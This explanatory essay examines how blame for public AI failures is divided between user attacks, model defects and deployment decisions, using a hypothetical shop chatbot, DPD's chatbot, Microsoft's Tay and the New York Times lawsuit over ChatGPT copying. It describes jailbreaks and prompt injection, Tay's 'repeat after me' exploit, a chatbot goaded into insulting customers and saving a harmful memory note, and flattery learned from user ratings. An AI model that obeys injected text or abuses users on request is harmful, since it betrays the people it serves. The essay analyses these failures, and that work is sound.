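# User attack, model defect or deployment decision: how the causes of public AI failures are disputed

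## Three explanations for one failure

When an AI system fails in public, the people involved often disagree about why. The company that runs it may say that a user attacked or misused it. Critics may blame a flaw in the underlying model, or a decision to release the system without enough protection. The dispute affects who pays for the damage, what rules lawmakers write and which part of the system engineers repair. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and near-harms, held more than 1,200 entries by October 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from a research centre at Georgetown University. Editors compile the entries mostly from news reports.

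Suppose an online furniture shop puts a chatbot on its website, using a language model that an AI company developed. The shop wrote the chatbot's instructions, connected it to the order system and switched on a feature that saves notes from one chat for use in the next. One evening a customer whose sofa is late goads the chatbot by telling it that rude banter is the house style. After a few tries, it calls him an idiot and saves a note that customers enjoy insults. By morning it has insulted forty people who had only asked for a delivery date.

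The shop announces that a user attacked its chatbot. An AI researcher blames the training, arguing that a well-trained model would not abuse people at a stranger's request. Then a former employee tells a reporter that the AI company had offered a filter for abusive language, and that the shop left it off because it slowed the replies. All three explanations can be right. The customer set out to make the chatbot misbehave, the model tended to go along with him, and the filter would have blocked the word "idiot" before anyone read it.

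Something similar happened to the parcel company DPD in January 2024. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that a London musician, Ashley Beauchamp, could not get DPD's chatbot to connect him to a person. He asked it for a joke, then for a poem about its own failings, and he got it to swear. DPD blamed an error "after a system update". An onlooker on X blamed companies that adopt the technology "without a clue what they're doing". *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (OECD, 2024), an AI-written entry in the intergovernmental body's incident monitor, attributes the episode to the update and also mentions that Beauchamp "tested the bot's limits". DPD did not specify in its comment what the update had changed, so the comment does not show whether the fault lay in the model, its instructions or a filter.

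### Where a fault can lie

Different organisations often control different layers of a chatbot like the shop's. One firm may train the model and another may build the product around it, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI.

Training comes first. The developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and the model picks up both useful and unwanted tendencies. To curb the unwanted ones, the developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. But users may rate agreeable answers above correct ones, which encourages flattery, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework for explaining failures of AI systems that act through software tools. A model with that habit would be easy for the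 furniture customer to manipulate.

The other layers surround the trained model. The system prompt is standing instructions that the developer or deployer places before every conversation. Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. Permissions and tools determine what the system can read, store or do, and Ezell and colleagues list excessive access to tools among the common problems. The input includes the user's words and any web page or email that the system reads.

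Human supervision is the last layer, and it can fail even when people are paid to watch. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that a testing organisation used to detect cheating in an English exam for immigrants to the UK. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result was invalidated, yet reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas based on those decisions.

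| Layer | Who usually controls it | What went wrong at the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and feedback | Developer | The model learned to go along with whoever is talking |
| System prompt | Deployer or developer | The instructions asked for friendliness and had no rule on abuse |
| Filters | Deployer or developer | The shop left the abuse filter off |
| Permissions and tools | Deployer | The chatbot could carry notes from one customer's chat into another's |
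| User input | User | A customer goaded it |
| Human supervision | Deployer | Nobody checked the chats overnight |

Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes running through such layers. In one of their examples, an AI agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. Both the malicious page and the weak check on what the agent reads are causes, and different people can fix them, one by blocking the page and another by improving the check.

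### Attack, misuse, model defect, deployment decision

The developer builds an AI system, the deployer puts it into service and the user interacts with it. In Hoffmann's example, OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, so OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and deployer. The EU's AI Act divides the roles slightly differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a company that has an AI system built and puts it into service under its own name as a "provider", the Act's term for the developer. A shop that puts its own brand on its chatbot may therefore legally be both provider and deployer.

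An attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system behave in a way its maker did not intend. A jailbreak is an attack in which the user writes an input to get the model past its own restrictions. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and Hoffmann counts jailbreaks as prompt injections too.

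The definition of an attack depends on intent, so people can agree on every word of a transcript and still disagree about whether it shows one. The furniture customer made up a house style to get the result they wanted, while Beauchamp more or less just asked. Someone who swears at a chatbot in anger and gets sworn at in return has not attacked it.

Misuse means using a system's working functions for a harmful purpose or in a way its terms forbid. Hoffmann reports that in 2023, users of the forum 4chan made hateful voice impersonations of celebrities with ElevenLabs' voice generator, which required no malfunction in the generator. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, classifies cases by a similar rule and lists deployers, as well as users and outsiders, as possible misusers. An incident classed as misuse is therefore not always the user's doing. Attack and misuse also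 overlap, since people often jailbreak a model to misuse it, for instance to write phishing emails.

A model defect is a harmful tendency that training put into the model or failed to remove. A model that turns abusive after mild coaxing has a defect in this sense, even if its developer never taught it to be abusive.

A deployment decision is a choice made outside the model's training about release, instructions, permissions, safeguards or supervision. The missing filter and the shared notes are both examples. Such a decision can do harm even when the system works as intended and nobody attacks it. Hoffmann describes an audit of Amazon's product search, which found that the search ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones while promoting popular and relevant goods, as it normally does.

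Outsiders often cannot tell these explanations apart from the output alone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes a causal taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for recording why an incident happened. Most of the categories are attacks or tampering, but the taxonomy also includes a model that functions faithfully and produces something harmful without any attack. An investigator without access to the model may be unable to distinguish faults in the model from faults triggered by the input.

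### An attack needs a weakness

The customer's trick worked because of a vulnerability, a weakness that an attack needs in order to succeed. A company that reports a successful attack is therefore also reporting a vulnerability, whether it means to or not. Calling the failure an attack doesn't rule out a defect, although press statements often treat the two as rival explanations. The weakness may be outside the model, such as a missing filter or an overly broad permission.

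According to NIST, language models are built to receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can slip instructions in as data, an attack called prompt injection. SQL injection exploited a similar flaw in database software. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and programmers learned to block the attack by keeping commands and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely, because models don't inherently distinguish instructions from data.

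If every vulnerability counted as a defect, every language model would be defective and the word would be useless. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, though the expert time needed to discover one is rising for some models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a more than hundredfold spread across four leading models in the cost of reliably defeating their safeguards. Two of the four withstood every attack the testers ran. It seems fairer to ask how much effort an attack took, and how much resistance people could reasonably expect, than to ask whether it worked. A model that fails only after long expert effort probably isn't defective, but the furniture chatbot gave way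 after a few lines of banter, which is closer to a defect.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets a standard of this kind. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. This legal sense of "defect" is wider than a model defect because it covers the whole product, so a badly configured product could fail the test even if its model is sound.

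### Four questions in one argument

The usual first test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. If it would not have, the factor is a but-for cause. Forty people would have received ordinary answers about deliveries if the customer had not goaded the chatbot, if the model had declined to insult anyone, if the filter had been on, or if notes from one chat had never reached another. Each of these factors passes the test, but so does the sofa's late delivery, which nobody would put in an incident report. The test can fail when either of two factors would have caused the harm alone, which is a problem for formal accounts of causation. In practice, people tend to pick one of several but-for causes and call it "the cause", a habit known as causal selection.

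Disputes about a public AI failure concern what caused the harm, who is to blame, who must pay and what change would prevent a repeat. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Blame depends on what people intended and what they should have foreseen. The customer meant to provoke a chatbot and probably never thought about forty strangers, while the shop meant no harm but knew about the filter. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum from pure accident to malice, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in between. Much of the dispute over AI failures concerns this middle range.

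Different rules determine who pays compensation. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable even if they were not at fault, provided the claimant proves the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court requires, the court must presume the defect. The injured person's own fault may reduce the manufacturer's liability, but an outsider's contribution, such as exploiting a security hole, does not.

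In the furniture shop case, insults alone would not entitle anyone to compensation under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. But injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Suppose one of the forty customers suffers such damage, and a court finds the chatbot defective and the shop liable as its manufacturer. The shop could not reduce her claim by pointing to the man who goaded the chatbot. If he were the one who fell ill, the shop could try to reduce his claim because of his own conduct, so the compensation could differ even though the causes were the same. Where the shop and the AI company are both liable, the customer can seek the full sum from either, and the two companies can then argue about how to split it.

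According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the product liability directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Politicians disagree about whether AI needs further rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament over a separate AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm from their models, as other manufacturers are. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Under that Act, an AI malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to grave harm can be a "serious incident", and the definition has no exception for attacks.

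Blaming an attack can also protect a company's reputation, because it makes the company a victim, while a missing filter makes it look careless. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that Google's shares fell nearly 8%, or $109 billion, in one day after its chatbot Bard got a fact wrong in a promotional video. With so much money at stake, a company's first explanation deserves some caution, though it can be self-serving and still be true.

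Prevention is the most practical question, and mistakes about the cause matter most here. The best repair may fall to someone who deserves little blame. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that change as they run, warns that operators may retrain a model when they should isolate its stored memory, or blame a user's instruction when the decisive input came from untrusted data that a tool returned. The furniture shop could make a similar mistake by acting on its own statement and banning the customer, which would leave the note about insults in the chatbot's memory. Deleting the note would stop the current trouble, but the next customer with a late sofa could start it again unless the shop also turned on the filter or stopped sharing notes between chats.

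## Microsoft's Tay, 2016: "a coordinated attack"

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Tay had the persona of a young American woman, and Microsoft aimed it at people aged 18 to 24 to study how they talk. Within a day it had posted messages that denied the Holocaust, called for genocide and insulted a game developer who was already a frequent target of online harassment. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

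Tay is now *Incident 6* in the AI Incident Database. Users dictated many of Tay's worst posts to it word for word, so the usual account, that an innocent bot learned racism from the internet, is probably wrong about those posts.

### An afternoon on Twitter

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day's events on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a 4chan board whose members enjoy provoking people. A magazine account in the AI Incident Database describes a 4chan post that urged readers to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. For nearly six hours the attempts to provoke Tay were more or less random. They got some laughs, but Thomas found no sign that they had corrupted the bot.

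At about 16:50 a Twitter user accidentally discovered a command. If someone typed "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would try and then posted whatever that person typed next. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that it worked.

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* follows one user who tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay in ordinary conversation. Tay declined to comment, so the user switched to "repeat after me". According to the blogger Davi Ottenheimer in *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016), people would then screenshot only the last step, which made the dictated words look like Tay's own. Users also sent in pictures of Hitler to abuse a feature that circled a face in a photo and put a message over it.

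Tay posted its last message just after midnight, and Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst of its earlier messages. On 30 March the company accidentally put Tay back online, as the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped recounts, and soon withdrew it again.

### What Microsoft admitted

Microsoft explained the failure three times in two days, and the explanation changed. Its first statement, quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), attributed the trouble to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Another statement, an email reproduced in Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky's *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), described a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Lee's later apology, preserved in the AI Incident Database, called the effort an attack.

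Lee's text contains all three of the usual explanations. He wrote that the attackers "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", which describes both a user attack and a model defect. He also wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". That oversight belongs with deployment decisions, because Microsoft released Tay without a safeguard it needed.

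It is less clear whether Tay had a model defect. Lee never said where the vulnerability lay, but his remark that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people" suggests that Tay's learning was at fault. If so, Tay had a model defect, because it learned a harmful tendency from training that continued after release. But if the vulnerability was a copying command that an engineer had left in, the model may have had little to do with it.

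Lee also took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", but he did not say that Microsoft should have checked posts before they appeared or started somewhere other than Twitter, which he called the "logical place" to reach a massive group of users. Still, he admitted to more than DPD did eight years later, when it blamed an unspecified update.

The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that Lee did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked, and the BBC and PCWorld made much the same point. Microsoft may have had a decent reason to withhold the details while it still planned to bring Tay back, since a full description would have helped the next attacker. That reason became much weaker once Microsoft gave up on Tay.

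### Dictation or learning

In the popular story about Tay, racist messages from some users changed the replies that others received. That would require something to carry over from one user to another, like the furniture chatbot's saved note. Tay could repeat words a user dictated without any such carry-over.

Thomas at first wrote that dictated text entered Tay's stock of phrases and came back in later conversations. He soon withdrew the claim because he could find no case of Tay reusing such text. BuzzFeed News reported that the "repeat after me" game had taught Tay hate speech, but its examples were of dictation and picture captions.

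Ottenheimer, The Verge and Business Insider each described how many of the offensive posts came from a particular mechanism, but none gave a percentage. Ottenheimer came nearest to a count. He wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of posts and that the cause was "almost always dictation", but he published only a small, non-random sample. The Verge searched more than 96,000 posts and attributed "many" of the nastiest to copying. Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016) gave the proportion only as "some — but not all".

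A rough tally of individual posts is possible. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, record that Tay complied when a user asked it to repeat a white-supremacist slogan, and Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* cites a reply about the Holocaust that was not a repeat. With the press reports, that makes eight posts or groups of posts:

| What Tay posted | How it came about |
|---|---|
| A call for genocide | Apparently dictated |
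| A white-supremacist slogan | Dictated |
| A claim that the comedian Ricky Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler" | Reply to a question about whether he is an atheist |
| A transphobic remark about Caitlyn Jenner | Reply to a mention of her former name |
| A denial of the Holocaust | Reply, not dictated |
| Comments on pictures of Hitler | Picture-captioning feature |
| An insult to the game developer Zoe Quinn | Another user prompted it, but the method is unclear |
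| Praise of Hitler in a post about 9/11 | Unclear |

Dictation accounts for two of the eight posts, the captioning feature for one and Tay's own replies for three. This hardly refutes Ottenheimer, because eight posts out of 96,000 are a tiny selection and reporters had reason to look for undictated ones, which made better stories. But dictation clearly does not explain every post.

A post that no user dictated doesn't show that Tay had learned from the trolls, either. Microsoft had built Tay from public data, with help from improvisational comedians, before the trolls arrived. Neff and Nagy describe a program that stored recorded conversations, searched them and ranked the possible answers. The remark about Gervais could have come from that stored material. Thomas read it as the kind of clumsy sentence that software produces when it draws on a large body of text. If he is right, the fault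 was in Tay before launch.

Tay's inconsistency supports the same conclusion. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cancer" and had also written "i love feminism now". That looks more like a program selecting from many people's sentences than one that racists had made consistently racist.

A chatbot can learn racism from its users. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after launch, and who traced the change in the logs to one particularly vitriolic user. Nobody outside Microsoft could do the same for Tay. According to AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016), the offensive posts disappeared from Twitter and survived as screenshots. In April 2016, Heinz asked a mailing list of internet researchers whether anyone had saved the originals (*TayTweets Dataset?*, 2016). A colleague's search found about 122,000 posts that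 mentioned Tay and none by Tay itself. Some snapshots survived in a web archive, but screenshots over-represent the most inflammatory posts, and many omit the message that came before.

Microsoft also never disclosed whether an engineer had written the repeat command or Tay had learned it. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that it was a leftover rule from ALICE, a free chatbot library. His evidence is thin. When he typed "repeat after me" into a public version of ALICE, it replied with three dots, although it did copy him when he typed "repeat this".

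### Who got the blame

Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) studied press coverage of Tay in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*. They collected 56 stories from 13 online outlets, seven in Spanish and six in English, chosen for their readership or standing in Spain. Three coders sorted the stories into five "frames", the angles from which a story can present an event: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and the attribution of responsibility. The coders also recorded whom or what each story treated as cause, culprit and victim. Agreement between them was 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

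Half the stories were mainly about responsibility. Of the whole sample, 40% blamed Twitter users (roughly 22 stories) and 17% blamed Microsoft (roughly ten). A third presented Tay itself as the victim, in some cases as a "baby robot". Only 12% presented the women and minorities insulted by the posts as the victims.

Suárez-Gonzalo and her colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's version of events. They write that most stories explained the failure as an orchestrated attack, but by their own figures only a third did. Almost the same share pointed either to the interaction between people and software (18%) or to the machine-learning code (14%). Reporters were split on the cause, but they blamed users more than twice as often as they blamed the company. The sample is also limited, because its stated collection period, April to November 2016, began after both of Tay's appearances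 on Twitter.

It is also unclear how much reporters took from Microsoft. Business Insider's report, which includes the company's first statement but not the apology, already said that racists had "spotted a vulnerability" and exploited it, and that Tay's racism was "not a product of Microsoft or of Tay itself". The non-profit Future of Life Institute (2016) noticed the same tendency to blame users within days, but added that most of the stories it had sampled stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the trouble. A study that records one main culprit per story can easily miss criticism of the company later in the story.

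Neff and Nagy studied the public's reaction instead. They gathered 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted under three hashtags between 23 March and 6 April. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared impressions. Some people saw Tay as a victim, a naive creature that human nastiness had corrupted, and blamed society or millennials. Others saw a threat and brought up Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy do not report how many tweets expressed each view, and their sample would have missed people who discussed Tay without using the hashtags, so the study is good evidence that both reactions existed but gives little evidence of how common they were.

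Some people blamed malicious users and others blamed a runaway machine, but both explanations largely leave out Microsoft's choices. Neff and Nagy find both unsatisfying and propose "symbiotic agency", meaning that people and software produce the behaviour together, and that what people imagine a bot can do affects how they use it. They point to XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, which ran on similar code and by all accounts behaved well. This is in effect a but-for argument that Tay might not have failed with other users on another platform, though it doesn't excuse Microsoft, which chose the platform.

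### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

Miller and colleagues think that Microsoft should have expected trouble even if it could not have predicted this particular kind. They define learning software as any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. An ordinary program's code stays as it was when tested, but learning software keeps changing after its public release, so its developer cannot be confident of what it will do and should plan for surprises. They had argued similarly in 2008 that ignorance of a program's eventual behaviour does not excuse the people who deploy it.

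They say Microsoft should have started with volunteers in a controlled setting and filtered Tay's input. They also want longer testing, openness about what developers do not know, and something like the boards that review university research on human subjects. At the very least, they argue, staff should have monitored Tay closely during its first 24 hours. They suspect that Microsoft may have acted only when Twitter users objected.

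Their argument fits the popular story better than it fits the evidence. If users dictated most of the worst posts, Tay's learning had little to do with them. A command that repeats whatever a stranger types is predictable. This arguably strengthens the case against Microsoft, because a tester could have found the fault in a minute by typing a slur after "repeat after me". Thomas therefore blames a failure of ordinary quality control, though he concedes that he had no access to Tay's code or test results.

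Microsoft had precedents to learn from. NDTV describes *Bot or Not?*, a 2014 game whose bot learned from its conversations and began to go wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. Twitter's harassment problem was also well known. In Fortune (2016), the AI commentator Azeem Azhar suggested a list of banned words, a narrower range of replies, or human moderation for the first few days. Even moderation was feasible. Tay posted 96,000 times in 16 hours, or 100 times a minute, so if each post took five seconds to check, nine moderators working at once could have read them all before they went out.

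The best defence of Microsoft starts with the precautions it took. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some word filters, for vulgarity and similar content, though Business Insider and Fortune both reported that it had none. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions prepared replies on sensitive subjects such as Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Lee described "a lot of filtering", stress tests and user studies with diverse groups. These precautions may have worked against simple provocation, if Thomas is right that 4chan's efforts failed for most of the day.

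Microsoft also had experience with chatbots. XiaoIce had 20 million registered users and had held more than 10 billion conversations. BuzzFeed News reports that the company had never seen anything like the Tay affair with its bots in China or Japan. Microsoft could reasonably have taken some confidence from that record.

Microsoft should not have been too reassured by XiaoIce, which talked to people on networks that were less public than Twitter, as Neff and Nagy note, whereas anyone who tricked Tay had an audience. The stress tests are also less reassuring than they first appear. Lee wrote that they were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", which is different from asking testers to try to make Tay misbehave.

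In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson thought that Microsoft should have known better but supported it for taking responsibility for the mistake. A colleague had argued that nobody blames Photoshop for the pictures people make with it. Bryson replied that Photoshop is a tool for making things, while Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had made and encouraged many people to talk to.

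Lee was right that people attacked Tay, and the instructions on 4chan show that at least part of the attack was coordinated. But it took persistence and no technical skill. With so many people trying, someone else would probably have found the command if the first user had not, so banning that user would have achieved little. Removing the command would have stopped the dictated posts, but Tay might still have made others, such as its claim that Hitler invented atheism.

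## Copied text in ChatGPT: a hacked product or a model that memorised

Many of Tay's worst posts repeated words that a user had just typed. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft over a different kind of copying. When the newspaper gave OpenAI's GPT-4 part of an old Times article, the model produced the next paragraphs almost word for word, though they were not in the prompt. OpenAI replied that the Times had hacked its product, and the Times answered that it had only detected what OpenAI took.

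### How a model stores a passage

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gives a higher probability to whichever word came next in the training text. The model mostly learns general patterns of language and fact this way, and it contains no library of articles. But when the same passage appears many times, the adjustments add up, and the model can come to give that passage's exact words a high probability. Given the opening, it then continues with the rest. Researchers call this memorisation, and the lawyers in the case call the resulting output "regurgitation".

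A model's chance of reproducing a passage is its chance of getting the first word right, multiplied by its chance of getting the second right, and so on. A model that gives each correct word in a 50-word passage a probability of 50% will produce the whole passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 90% it will succeed about once in 200 attempts, and at 99% more than half the time. A long exact copy is therefore good evidence that the passage was in the model's training data, unless the passage consists of stock phrases.

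OpenAI (2024) called memorisation "a rare failure of the learning process" in a statement twelve days after the Times sued. It said this happens more often when a text appears more than once in the training data, for instance because many websites carry it. That describes a model defect, though few people would object to a model memorising some texts, such as proverbs.

ChatGPT can also copy text it has not memorised, because it can fetch web pages while it answers. OpenAI withdrew one feature in July 2023 after learning that the feature could reproduce current content in unintended ways. The lawsuit covers both memorised and fetched text, but the hacking argument concerns memorised text.

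### The hundred examples

Exhibit J to the complaint by The New York Times (2023) contains one hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing the newspaper's journalism. In one, the prompt is an excerpt from a 2012 article about Apple, cut off mid-sentence after "Apple — and". GPT-4 completed the sentence and went on to the article's staff figures: 43,000 Apple employees in the United States, 20,000 overseas, and more than 400,000 Americans at General Motors in the 1950s.

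OpenAI's first statement, like Peter Lee's apology for Tay, contained all three usual explanations. OpenAI blamed the model by calling regurgitation "a rare bug". It mentioned measures to keep copied text out of answers, which are deployment decisions and had evidently not caught these examples. It also accused the Times of misuse, saying it suspected that the newspaper had pasted in long excerpts and either told the model to regurgitate or picked the best results from many attempts.

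By late February OpenAI's lawyers had shifted their emphasis to the last of these. In their motion to dismiss, quoted in *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, they accused the Times of having "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". They wrote that the hired tester made "tens of thousands of attempts", using "deceptive prompts" that broke the terms of use, and even then had to feed in parts of the articles he or she wanted back. In the same passage they accused the tester of "exploiting a bug" that OpenAI had promised to address, so they were admitting a vulnerability while alleging an attack.

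Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports that the Times answered in March that the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough to get ChatGPT to produce the copied text. That is hard to reconcile with "lengthy excerpts", although each description could be true of some examples.

A full record of the prompts would settle the point. In a 2024 letter to the court, The New York Times agreed to hand over much of what OpenAI wanted but withheld some material as legally privileged. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it. Outsiders therefore can't check the figure of tens of thousands, or how many articles the consultant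 tried without success.

### The case in New York

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the publishers proceed with a claim that OpenAI had contributed to copyright infringement by its users. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), he relied on the many examples in the publishers' exhibits and on their allegations of "widely publicized" infringement. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so Stein did not rule on whether the prompts behind the examples were fair.

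The publishers have since dropped that claim for a different reason, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, and Stein dismissed it for good in August 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). The case is now less about what users do with ChatGPT and more about what OpenAI itself copied.

The main remaining question is whether that copying was "fair use", the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. Regurgitation still matters because courts consider whether a use gives the public a substitute for the original. The Times and other news publishers, whose suits the court has combined, say that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole archives to build competing products. OpenAI says that its models learn facts and language from the articles and almost never display the articles themselves.

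On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide without a trial. PPC Land reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* that the publishers are pressing their claim about copied output only against Microsoft for now, because they first want a ruling on their complaint that OpenAI destroyed evidence. In October the publishers argued that training on news and retrieving it to answer questions both serve the articles' original purpose of informing readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The US Justice Department supports OpenAI.

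On 2 November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Rijo also describes a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and sides with neither party. The foundation considers the training probably lawful, but thinks that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) expected a decision within months on whether any of the case goes to trial in 2027. OpenAI's running commentary, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, still calls the prompting behind Exhibit J "a clear misuse of our products".

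### The Munich judgment

A German court has ruled on whether users are responsible for what their prompts produce. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of lyrics by nine well-known authors verbatim in response to simple requests. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, reports that the court largely found for GEMA on 11 November 2025. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose information and to pay damages. It rejected only a claim that ChatGPT had harmed the authors' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

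OpenAI argued that its models learn statistical patterns and do not store particular texts. It also argued that users are responsible for any infringement, because the model answers only when someone writes a prompt. The law firm CMS describes both arguments in its account of the case.

The judges rejected the second argument because the users had only written simple prompts, while OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and designed the architecture. OpenAI was therefore responsible for the memorisation, and its models determined the specific content of the output. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives this reasoning, and Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* likewise reports that simple prompts do not shift liability to the user. The reasoning would allow a different result if a user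 contributed much more, for instance by pasting in half the song.

Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court treated the memorised lyrics inside the model as one copy and their appearance in an answer as another. German law lets companies copy texts to prepare them for data analysis, but the court held that this exception does not cover training the model. On that view, the infringement was complete before any user entered a prompt, and a prompt could only reveal it.

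The judgment is not final, and an appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The same source identifies the models as ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o.

### How much text comes out

Experts for both sides in the New York case have measured how often OpenAI's models copy news articles. Most of the figures made public come from OpenAI's own motion, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), so OpenAI selected them.

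ChatGPT rarely copied text in ordinary use. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies, about one in 830,000 conversations. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and the longest passages they identified were 29 and 43 words long. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the rate for books at no more than 0.00007% of conversations, usually with a few dozen copied words.

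The publishers dispute the sample. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and that it replaced about a tenth of the 20 million sampled conversations because of deletions and processing errors. They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. That would hide copying from live pages more than copying from memory. They also say OpenAI blacked out so many names and web domains that articles became hard to find. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called the first version of the data "unusable", and the publishers say the later version still hampers their searches. The motion was undecided when both sides filed in September.

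OpenAI's filter against regurgitation could also make the model seem to memorise less than it does, by stopping copied text from reaching the user. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These seem to have contained no more copying than the rest, so the filter probably doesn't explain the low rate. PPC Land mentions 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, which is the total for the two sets. If the 68 include the 24, the other 44 came from the older conversations, a rate of about one in two million.

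The rate counts every conversation, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so it does not show how often ChatGPT copies when somebody asks for an article. It also applies to a very large number of conversations. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation and the rate in the sample held, ChatGPT would copy a passage from these publishers about 1,200 times a week.

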